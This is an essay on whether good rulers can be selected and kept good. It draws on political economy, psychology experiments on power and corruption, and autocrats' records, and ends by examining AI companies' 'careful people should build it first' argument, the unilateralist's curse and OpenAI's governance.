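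People benefit from good conduct while it lasts, even when it is imitation. In Besley's model, voters are better off overall when more bad politicians imitate good ones. With the same 20 per cent of politicians being good, full imitation makes the first decision right every time instead of 20 per cent of the time, a gain of 80 percentage points. But voters can't later weed out the bad politicians. Without imitation, they would keep the 20 good politicians in every 100 and replace the other 80, and 16 of the replacements would be good, so the second decision would be right 36 per cent of the time. With full imitation it is right 20 per cent of the time, a loss of 16 points.

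So voters gain from imitation unless the second decision is more than five times as important as the first. A mayor's second term is about as important as the first. But a guardian is tested in minor offices, and the next decision might be whether to release a technology that can't be recalled, which could easily be thousands of times as important.

Watching candidates more closely doesn't settle who is well motivated. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, point out that politicians behave differently when voters know more about them, so better-informed voters are not clearly better off. Lockwood and Le (2026), in *Trust in Political Institutions and Electoral Accountability*, describe a common result in this field, that better information makes politicians behave better but makes good ones harder to select. Similarly, a badly motivated virologist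 will follow the rules while a laboratory's cameras are running, so the recordings are weak evidence of what she would do if she controlled the cameras.

Besley's simplest model assumes that good politicians always do the right thing. In Lockwood and Le's version, good politicians also want to stay in office, and sometimes choose a policy they know is wrong because voters associate it with good politicians. A well-meaning virologist might likewise refuse an experiment she knows is safe and useful, because refusing looks responsible. A selection process that rewards looking good can therefore lead good people to make worse decisions, as well as hide bad people.

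Lockwood and Le also drop the assumption that voters know what share of candidates is good. Voters who don't know this share learn about all politicians from each one's conduct. When an incumbent behaves well, voters also think better of the unknown challenger, so good conduct gives the incumbent less of an advantage. Lockwood and Le find that bad politicians then have less reason to imitate good ones. Anyone choosing guardians would be very unsure what share of candidates is good, because there have been too few guardians to estimate it from.

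### Sacrifice, reluctance and long acquaintance

People have long looked for signs of virtue that are more reliable than everyday good conduct. A sign is useful only if bad candidates are less willing or less able to produce it than good ones.

Sacrifice often fails to meet this condition. Someone who gives away a fortune to win an office has shown only that the office is worth more to him than the fortune, and bad candidates may value it most. Francesco Caselli and Massimo Morelli argue in *Bad Politicians* that dishonest people can get more out of holding office, which leaves voters short of good candidates. If the office is worth $2 million to an honest person and $5 million to a crook, only the crook will pay an entrance fee of $3 million.

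Plato's ban on private property works better because it makes office less attractive to people who want to get rich, while being only a small sacrifice for those who don't care about money. But it doesn't deter people who love power for its own sake or who sincerely want to force a cruel ideal on everyone else.

Even an enormous sacrifice may show a person's commitment to a cause without showing how they would use power. Nelson Mandela spent 27 years in prison for fighting white rule in South Africa, and he left the presidency after one term. Robert Mugabe spent about ten years in detention for opposing white rule in Rhodesia, and then led Zimbabwe for 37 years, until the army forced him out. Both had shown that they would suffer to end white rule, but this was little evidence of how either man would treat people who later opposed him.

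A sacrifice is better evidence of good motives if the person had nothing to gain from it. A technician who reports a safety breach, knowing that it will probably end her career, comes close to passing Glaucon's test. But such a sacrifice is good evidence only as long as nobody expects a reward for it. If a committee announced that it would choose guardians from among whistle-blowers, some people would report breaches just to become guardians.

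Plato put more weight on reluctance. In *The Republic*, Socrates says that good people won't rule for money or honour, but will do it to avoid being ruled by someone worse. He later adds that a city is best governed by the people least eager to rule. His reason is that philosophers have a better life to go back to. A candidate who really is in that position has less motive to abuse power.

However, appearing reluctant is easy, so ambitious people will do it wherever others admire it. In 27 BC Octavian, who had just won Rome's civil wars, told the Senate that he was giving up his powers. The senators protested and gave him the provinces where most of the army was stationed, along with the name Augustus. He ruled for another forty years. George Washington's resignation as commander of the American army in 1783 was much better evidence of reluctance, because he went home and left Congress in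 charge. Choosing only reluctant rulers would also exclude people who want power for a good reason, such as a scientist who sees a disaster coming and thinks she can prevent it.

Knowing a candidate for a long time ought to help, because a bad one has to resist more temptations to pass as good. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are good and never give in, while bad candidates have a 50 per cent chance of giving in at each independent trial. A candidate who resists once has a 33 per cent chance of being good. After resisting five times, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵), or 89 per cent.

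But the trials may not be independent. Suppose half of the bad candidates give in to every temptation, while the other half are patient enough to wait for supreme power. The first trial again raises the chance to 33 per cent, because it removes all the impulsive ones, but a hundred more trials would not raise it further. Plato's fifteen years of minor office have the same weakness. They would expose greedy and impulsive candidates, but a patient one could get through, and a patient tyrant is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one. Old friends know more if they met the candidate before he had any prospect of power, or have seen how he treats people who can do nothing for him.

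### Peer judgement and *The China Model*

Colleagues see some of those unguarded moments. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell argues that a large country can choose its top leaders for their ability and virtue, without national elections, while still holding local ones. He defines virtue mainly as wanting to serve the public and not using office to enrich oneself or one's family. He thinks ratings by officials of the same rank are a promising way to judge it. A superior tends to see an official on his best behaviour, and subordinates may punish a boss who makes them work hard, but colleagues can notice who takes credit for other people's work.

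Bell repeats Li Yuanchao's account of how the Chinese Communist Party's Organization Department, which Li then headed, chose its secretary general. Colleagues, including retired officials, nominated candidates, and more than ten people sat a written exam. The department displayed the papers in a corridor so that everyone could judge the results. Five candidates went on to an interview with ministers, vice-ministers and professors, while ordinary staff looked on. Inspectors then assessed the performance and virtue of the best three, giving more weight to virtue, and recommended two. A committee of twelve ministers made the final choice, which required at least eight votes.

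This procedure makes good motives harder to fake, because a bad candidate has to fool many people who have worked with him. But it depends on those people being good themselves. Colleagues may trade favourable ratings or mark down an honest official who might expose them. If 80 per cent of ministers were good, a committee of twelve picked at random would have at least eight good members about 93 per cent of the time. If only 20 per cent were good, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. Peer judgement could therefore keep a ruling group as good or as bad as it already is.

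Bell's critics have mostly objected that real promotions in China don't work as he describes. The political scientist Minxin Pei has documented officials buying and selling posts. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied members of the party's Central Committee and found no evidence that strong economic growth under an official led to a higher rank. They found that ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did. If the party doesn't reliably reward growth, which it can measure, it is hard to believe that it reliably rewards virtue.

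Zhou Yongkang is an awkward case for Bell. He rose through the party over several decades and joined its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, where he oversaw the police and courts. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. Bell treats corruption as a serious threat to political meritocracy, and a defender could say the conviction shows the party correcting its mistakes, but the party acted only after Zhou had retired. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it was punishing a corrupt official or the losing side in a power struggle, because that depends on the motives of the people who prosecuted him.

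### Who puts themselves forward

All these calculations start from a share of good candidates, and 20 per cent was only an example. The real share depends on who wants the job. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied this with 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and recorded the results, earning from half a rupee for a one up to three rupees for a six. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but one who reported far too many sixes probably had. About 34 per cent of the students reported totals that only one honest person in a hundred would reach.

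Students who appeared to cheat were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. To test whether the game was related to real corruption, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had tracked through surprise visits for a separate study. Nurses with above-average totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. Both differences are modest, and the students were only stating a preference, but the results suggest that people inclined to cheat found government work slightly more attractive.

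The study also gives reason not to rely on asking candidates directly. Survey questions about bribery didn't predict which nurses skipped work, and a game that was openly about deceiving another player didn't predict which students wanted government jobs. Hanna and Wang suspect that people can more easily give the expected answers when they see what a question is testing. The dice game worked partly because the students' careers didn't depend on it. If the government used it to hire people, applicants would soon learn to report about as many sixes as chance would produce.

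In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, the pattern was the opposite. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, the students silently guessed a die roll, saw the result on a screen, and then reported their guess, winning two kroner if it matched. An honest student would be right about one time in six, so the number of extra correct guesses gives an estimate of how often a student cheated. A student who reported 20 correct guesses probably cheated in about 40 per cent of the rounds.

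Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Public jobs in Denmark pay less than private ones, and the students who cared most about pay were more dishonest and less interested in public service. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between jobs at different imaginary wages and found that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates, which gives some support to Plato's idea of keeping rulers poor.

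Honesty in government may also reinforce itself. Caselli and Morelli argue that bad politicians make office less rewarding for good ones, perhaps because people don't want to belong to a profession with a bad name. Good people then stay away, which makes the average worse. Two similar countries could therefore end up with very different politicians. This could partly explain the difference between India and Denmark, although two groups of students aren't enough to establish that.

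Sweden has unusually good evidence about politicians themselves. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) covered all of the country's municipal politicians and national legislators. For the men, it used the intelligence and leadership tests that Sweden gave to military conscripts, usually at around eighteen and long before most of them ran for office. As Lockwood and Le note, the politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. They also compared well with their own brothers, so the difference wasn't just due to privileged families. These results are encouraging about competence, but the tests didn't measure honesty, and a clever leader with bad motives can do more harm.

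None of these studies examined a job like a guardian's. The Indian and Danish students were thinking of ordinary careers, in which an official might take bribes but could not rule the country. A post with vast and permanent power would presumably attract more people who want to abuse it, and low pay wouldn't deter those who want power more than money. The economist James Buchanan, whom Besley (2005) quotes in *The New Political Economy*, thought that improving politics meant improving its rules, not selecting morally superior people.

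### Whether people can recognise a cooperator

A more optimistic view is that people are quite good at judging character face to face. The economist Robert Frank has argued that honest people feel emotions such as guilt and sympathy that are hard to fake, so others can detect them. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then privately chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two in a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted what they would do. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can earn more by defecting.

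Participants could clearly predict, to some extent, who would cooperate. When they predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 74 per cent of all choices that were to cooperate. When they predicted that someone would defect, they were right 57 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of choices were defections.

This result is less impressive for someone trying to keep bad people out. The figures imply that participants recognised about 89 per cent of the cooperators but also mistook about 60 per cent of the defectors for cooperators. If people could judge would-be guardians equally well, and 20 per cent of the candidates were good, a favourable impression would raise the chance that a candidate was good from 20 per cent to only about 27 per cent.

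Later tests also found some ability, but not much. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people a television game show in which contestants could share a prize or try to take all of it. On average, viewers rated the contestants who cooperated as 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who didn't.

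The game show had much larger prizes than most laboratory experiments, so the ability doesn't vanish when people have a good reason to lie. But the contestants were ordinary people with little practice at deception. Someone who has spent twenty years seeking power has had a lot of practice, and the rivals who were worse at seeming sincere have mostly dropped out. Most citizens also never meet the candidates and see only speeches and interviews that the candidates have prepared for. A landlord choosing between two lodgers could sensibly pick the one who seemed more honest, since a mistake would cost a few months' rent. But if 20 per cent of the candidates to rule for life were good, someone who chose among them this way would still pick a bad one nearly three times in four.

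## What power does to those who hold it

Even if the citizens beat those odds and picked an honest ruler, they would still need her to stay honest once she could do as she liked. People who say that power corrupts often run together three claims: that bad people tend to seek power, that power reveals what people were like all along, and that it changes them. The difference between the last two matters to anyone designing a test for rulers. If power only reveals character, a ruler who turns out badly was already bad when he was examined, and a good enough examination might have caught him. If power changes people, an examiner could judge a candidate perfectly and still be wrong about her ten years later.

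It is hard to tell from the outside whether power has changed someone or freed them to express what was already there. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, allows for both, and says the change can be profound. Suppose a civil servant who has been polite to her staff for twenty years starts shouting at them when she becomes a minister. She may have come to think less of them, or she may have wanted to shout all along.

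### Plato, Kant and Acton on corruption

Plato was much less hopeful about rulers in the *Laws* (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926) than in the earlier *Republic*. In the later work, an unnamed Athenian explains why the kings of Argos and Messene ruined their cities. He says that no mortal soul, "when young and irresponsible", can hold the highest position on earth without being filled with folly. The Greek word translated as "irresponsible" described an official who didn't have to submit to an audit, so the warning is about power that nobody checks. The kings had sworn to respect limits on their power, but the Athenian thinks it was naive to rely on oaths.

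Plato's guardians don't start to rule until they are fifty, so a defender could say that this passage isn't about them. A later passage in the *Laws*, which has no age limit, concerns a man who understands perfectly well that the public good comes before his own. The Athenian says that if this man has absolute power and answers to nobody, he will not stick to this principle, because human nature will pull him towards greed and selfishness. The Athenian still thinks that a person with a divine gift for grasping the truth would need no laws above him. But he believes that few such people exist, if any, so a city should settle for the rule of law as second best.

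That looks like a retreat from *The Republic*, though scholars dispute how far Plato changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) notes that the Athenian also thinks the easiest way to give a new society good institutions would be through a good tyrant.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected philosopher-kings in the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, which he added to his essay on peace in 1796. He wrote that nobody should expect or even want kings to become philosophers, because "the possession of power inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". His worry was about competence, since a king could go on meaning well and still reason worse than before he was crowned. Kant wanted rulers to let philosophers speak freely in public and to listen to them.

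The best-known statement about what power does to those who hold it is Lord Acton's: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote it to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, in a letter included in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. First Things' *Power and corruption* explains that Acton, a Catholic historian, had harshly reviewed a work by Creighton on the popes for a journal that Creighton edited. Creighton published the review but complained to Acton privately. In his reply, before the famous sentence, Acton refused to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. He wrote that any presumption should run against the holders of power and grow as their power grows.

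In context, Acton's remark is advice about how much benefit of the doubt a historian should give. He then says that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes it worse. So he seems to have believed both that bad people rise and that power corrupts them further. He mentions reports that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. But a list of rulers' crimes can't show how those rulers would have behaved without power.

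### Giving people power at random

Experimenters can get around this problem by handing out power at random, so that the people who receive it are on average no different from those who don't. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the American psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students manage workers in a simulated company. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance. He randomly gave half of the managers the power to raise or cut pay, transfer workers and fire them, while the other half could only persuade. The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and were less keen to meet them, although the output was the same. They were also more likely to believe that the workers' effort was due to their own control. That belief may be reasonable for someone who can cut pay, and 28 people are too few to settle much. Still,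 the results suggest that power can quickly change how people see those below them.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used real money. In their first experiment, they picked 162 leaders at random from 478 business students in Switzerland. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190, and the points were worth cash. The leader could instead take 50 more points, which cost the follower 60, or give up 10 so that the follower gained 20. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra option that brought the leader 150 points and cost the followers 180 in total. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly was:

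| | Without the extra option | With the extra option |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader would choose. Only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option, and everybody heard this result. For the first five decisions, every leader had one follower. Then 72 leaders, chosen at random, got two more followers for the next five decisions and a far more lucrative selfish option for the last five. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same never chose the selfish option in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

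These results are good evidence that people behave worse when they have more power, but they don't show that power changed anyone's character. A leader who would never cheat someone for 50 points might always have been willing to do it for 150. The timing fits this explanation. The chance that a leader in the high-power group would choose selfishly all five times was 20 per cent at first, 25 per cent with more followers, and 39 per cent once the lucrative option appeared. The first rise was small enough to be random variation, while the second was clear. Having more followers also made selfishness look milder, because three people lost 20 points each instead of one person losing 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest a better test in which the leader's options for treating one follower stay the same while the leader gains power over other people.

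A new option can also change what seems normal. The economist John List found in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) that people who could share money with a stranger were much less generous when they could also take some of the stranger's money. A moderately selfish choice may feel like a compromise once a very selfish choice is available.

Bendahan and colleagues had given the leaders a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier, which is the closest this research comes to testing would-be guardians. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their scores made no significant difference to how much worse they behaved after gaining power. This gives reason to doubt that honesty strongly protects leaders from corruption. Bendahan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it did not protect them, because 168 leaders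 may be too few to detect a moderate effect. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

Mead and her colleagues (2018) tested whether power changes the person who holds it. They told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test, but told only half of them that they would be the boss in a group task, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Everyone then took a standard test of narcissism. Being the boss raised scores for entitlement and exploiting others, mainly among people with high testosterone. This comes closer to showing that power changes people, since being the boss altered how they described themselves as well as what they could get away with. But Mead measured the change within a single session, so it may have worn off soon afterwards.

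### Moral identity, and findings that failed

Some people may behave better with power. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured moral identity, or how much a person cares about being fair, caring and so on. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* reports that the study covered 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each undergraduate could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others, and every point improved their chance of winning $100. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points on average, and people with a strong one took about 5.5. Moral identity made little difference among those who had written about an ordinary day. The survey of working adults showed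 a similar pattern.

If that is right, the same promotion could make one official greedier and another more scrupulous, and a test of moral identity would help to tell them apart. However, these undergraduates only remembered having power. Bendahan and colleagues warn that this isn't the same as having power when making a decision, and that participants may guess what the experimenter expects. A candidate for high office could also easily claim to care a great deal about fairness. She may even be more willing than a ruler to lie about herself, since *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves.

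Several well-known findings about power were not reproduced when other researchers tested them. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their own forehead so that it looked right to them and backwards to others, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about twenty universities, did not find this effect. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested this with 200 people, participants said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their risk-taking changed.

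In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail, and stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, used the project's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. The guards may therefore have been cruel because they were following instructions rather than because they had power.

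Even the sounder experiments are very different from ruling a country. The leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average, at the expense of anonymous strangers, and had no reputation to protect. A ruler has far more to gain, years to get used to power, and staff who may be afraid to object. But most rulers risk exposure, and they may care about their country in a way that nobody cares about points in a game.

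Evidence from elected office points in the same direction as the experiments. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, 2014) compared Indian politicians who won their seats with the runners-up. The winners' declared wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. Since the runners-up had wanted the same job, ambition alone can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that some winners used the chances office gave them to get rich, but it can't show whether office also made them greedier.

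### The record of unchecked rulers

It is hard to judge dictators by their results, as supporters of benevolent dictatorship usually do. Even economic growth, the easiest result to measure, can mislead, because a dictator who takes over during a boom will look good whatever he does. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, dealt with this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes sharply afterwards in enough countries, the leaders were probably making a difference. Growth did change, but only in autocracies, and most of all where the ruler had no parties or legislature to deal with. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

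This is evidence that autocrats can do a lot of good or a lot of harm, but the deaths don't show which is more common. Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali's *How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (2020) examines that question with data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Some autocrats will preside over unusually high growth by luck. If a statistical test wrongly credits one in twenty rulers who made no difference, it will find about five apparent successes among a hundred such rulers. Rizio and Skali found about as many successful autocrats as luck would produce, but significantly more harmful ones than luck would produce. Growth under the successful ones was also similar to growth just before they took over, so they had mostly inherited it.

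Both studies rely on official growth figures, which autocrats can influence. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) checked such figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which gets brighter as an economy grows and which governments cannot edit. He found that the same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent. True growth of 2 per cent a year would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Over twenty years, an economy that had grown by 49 per cent would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

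Martínez found that innocent explanations, such as autocracies having different industries or worse statisticians, didn't account for the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as after their country became too rich to qualify for a form of foreign aid. It appeared only in the parts of the accounts that depend on the government's own information and that outsiders can do little to check.

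Citizens deciding whether to keep trusting an unchecked ruler have to look at the results, but the ruler controls the offices that report them. A good ruler and a bad one could publish the same growth figures, just as good and bad candidates can behave the same way before taking power. Satellite measurements of night-time light help check growth figures because the ruler doesn't control them, but they can't show how many prisoners the police have tortured.

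False reports can mislead the ruler too. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials afraid to disappoint their superiors greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. A better-intentioned ruler with the same frightened officials might have made some of the same mistakes, which gives Kant's worry about power and judgement a practical basis.

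### Singapore

Singapore is the strongest counter-example to the claim that great power always makes a ruler corrupt in the ordinary sense. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990, and his party has governed ever since. Income per person rose from about $430 in 1960 to about $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation, and the country has long ranked among the least corrupt in the world. Foreign companies and trading partners could see much of this for themselves, so the evidence doesn't depend on the government's word. Lee did use his power harshly. His government detained opponents without trial, and he sued others for defamation. But he didn't loot the country in his thirty-one years in office.

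Singapore is a weaker example of guardianship than it seems, because its rulers were never free of outside checks. The ruling party had to win elections, though it made them hard for its opponents to win. Singapore was also a small port with few natural resources, so it depended on foreign investors, who could leave if officials demanded bribes or courts ignored contracts. Ministers were very well paid, which is the opposite of what Plato advised. Lee's success might therefore owe as much to these conditions as to his character.

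A larger problem is that people chose Singapore as an example after seeing how it turned out. To judge unchecked rule fairly, we have to count all the rulers who looked about as promising when they took over, including the many who had fought colonial rule, promised development and asked for a free hand. Rizio and Skali's study comes closest to such a count, and its results are not favourable to the autocrats.

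A defender could answer that rulers would not be picked at random and that careful selection would produce more Lees. That is possible, but it requires a method that would have identified Lee in 1959 and rejected the others. The method would also have to be very reliable if the ruler controlled a dangerous technology, because a better successor can help a country recover from a decade of poor growth but can't undo the release of a virus.

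### What a test before appointment can predict

A test can predict how a candidate will behave at first, in a job that resembles the test. In the second Swiss experiment, honesty scores from a questionnaire given weeks earlier predicted the leaders' early decisions. Someone who steals from the petty cash will probably steal from the treasury too, so a trial in a minor office can rule out some bad candidates.

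Predictions about whether a ruler will stay good become less reliable the longer the ruler holds power. Suppose a series of trials shows that a candidate has an 89 per cent chance of being good and, for illustration, that a good ruler with unchecked power has a 5 per cent chance each year of turning bad, with no recovery. The chance that the ruler is good is about 85 per cent after one year (0.89 × 0.95), 53 per cent after ten (0.89 × 0.95¹⁰) and 32 per cent after twenty. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely differs from person to person. But unless it is close to zero, even an excellent test is a poor guide to how someone will behave as a ruler for life.

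Predictions are also poor when power brings options that the candidate never had before. The Swiss leaders' conduct worsened most after ten rounds, when they were first offered a much more tempting choice. Promoting people in small steps helps, because each post gives some evidence about how they would handle a slightly bigger one. But no earlier post can test how someone would handle power that nobody can take back. If the forty virologists ran a safe laboratory for ten years, a city could sensibly trust them to run another. Their record would be much weaker evidence of what they would do if they alone held a deadly virus and the vaccine against it.

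## AI developers as the trusted few

People who feared that advanced AI could be disastrous founded several of the companies that now build it. They went ahead because they expected others to build it anyway and thought it would go better in their own hands. Their position is a lot like that of the forty virologists, except that the founders have already decided to run the experiment.

### The argument that careful people should build it first

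In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through a lawsuit. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, made a similar argument in a September 2026 essay. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he wrote that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it, but that rushing would be reckless too. He wants Anthropic to show that a company can build AI carefully and still make money.

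The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology soon, whatever we do.
2. The result will be much safer if careful people are in the lead.
3. If we join in, we will take the place of less careful builders instead of adding to their number.
4. We understand the dangers, and how to reduce them, better than our rivals do.
5. We will put safety and the public ahead of money and power, even if this costs us the lead.

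Of these claims, only the promise to put safety first is about the developers' character. The claim to understand the dangers better is about technical competence, which outsiders can partly check. The rest are forecasts about what companies and governments will do, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at such forecasts.

The argument depends heavily on the easily overlooked premise that the careful company takes a rival's place. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls from 30 to 10 per cent. If both go ahead, the risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 per cent, so the careful company has raised it by joining in. The careful company also raises the risk if the careless one probably wouldn't have succeeded.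 If the careless company had a one-in-four chance of success, the risk from it alone would have been 7.5 per cent, which is lower than the careful company's 10 per cent.

So far, founders who said they cared about safety have mostly added to the number of companies building AI. OpenAI didn't displace Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and two OpenAI co-founders also started companies: Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. None of the older companies stopped. In the founders' defense, there is some evidence that a careful company also changes how its rivals behave, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on dangerous capabilities after Anthropic published one in 2023. But a new competitor also gives every company a reason to hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

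The promise to put safety first also conflicts with the reason for joining. A founder who believes that careful people must stay in the lead will think that slowing down lets somebody worse take it. However dangerous the next step looks, she can always tell herself, without being greedy or dishonest, that a rival would take it less carefully.

### The unilateralist's curse

The problem gets worse when several groups reason this way at once. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

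The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone in it. Each member estimates whether acting would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If acting would in fact be harmful, one member with a large enough error can cause the harm. That member will usually be the one who has underestimated the danger most, even if everyone in the group is able and well meaning.

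Suppose that several groups could each develop a dangerous technology, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten, it is about 65 per cent, so the mistake is more likely than not even though each group has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it.

AI developers don't judge independently, because their staff read the same papers and move from one company to another. If the five groups all shared a single opinion half of the time, the chance that at least one would go ahead would fall from 41 per cent to about 25 per cent (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 41). But competition makes going ahead more likely, because once one company does so, its rivals can truthfully say that somebody is building the technology anyway. One company's mistake may therefore lead all five to go ahead.

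Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should be more willing to go along with the group. They could share their evidence before anyone acts, or discount their own optimism because the others' decision to hold back is evidence of danger. They could also agree to a vote. If the five groups needed a majority to proceed, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent if they judge independently. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 did something similar, though without a vote. A rule that lets any one member veto a project has the opposite fault, because one excessive pessimist can stop something useful.

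### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders saw that one of them might end up with too much power. They had set it up as a nonprofit, and in 2017 they discussed adding a company that could raise money from investors. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Musk had said that he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. In the same email, they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

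Sutskever and Brockman had worked closely with both men for nearly two years and could question them whenever they liked, but they still couldn't tell why either man wanted power. The public, which knows these people from interviews, is much less able to judge them. The email proposed that OpenAI avoid any structure in which one person could choose to become a dictator. This was sensible because it didn't require anyone to work out who was good.

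In 2019 OpenAI created a company with limits on investors' profits and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors chose one another and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to the investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them probably for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

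The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but the staff were able to reverse the decision. They may have been right to want him back, though many were also about to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying intact. A new board had a law firm review the affair and reported in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff corrected a mistake or defeated the one safeguard meant to protect the public.

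OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. Its stake was then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but when the new structure took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been deciding whether to remove themselves.

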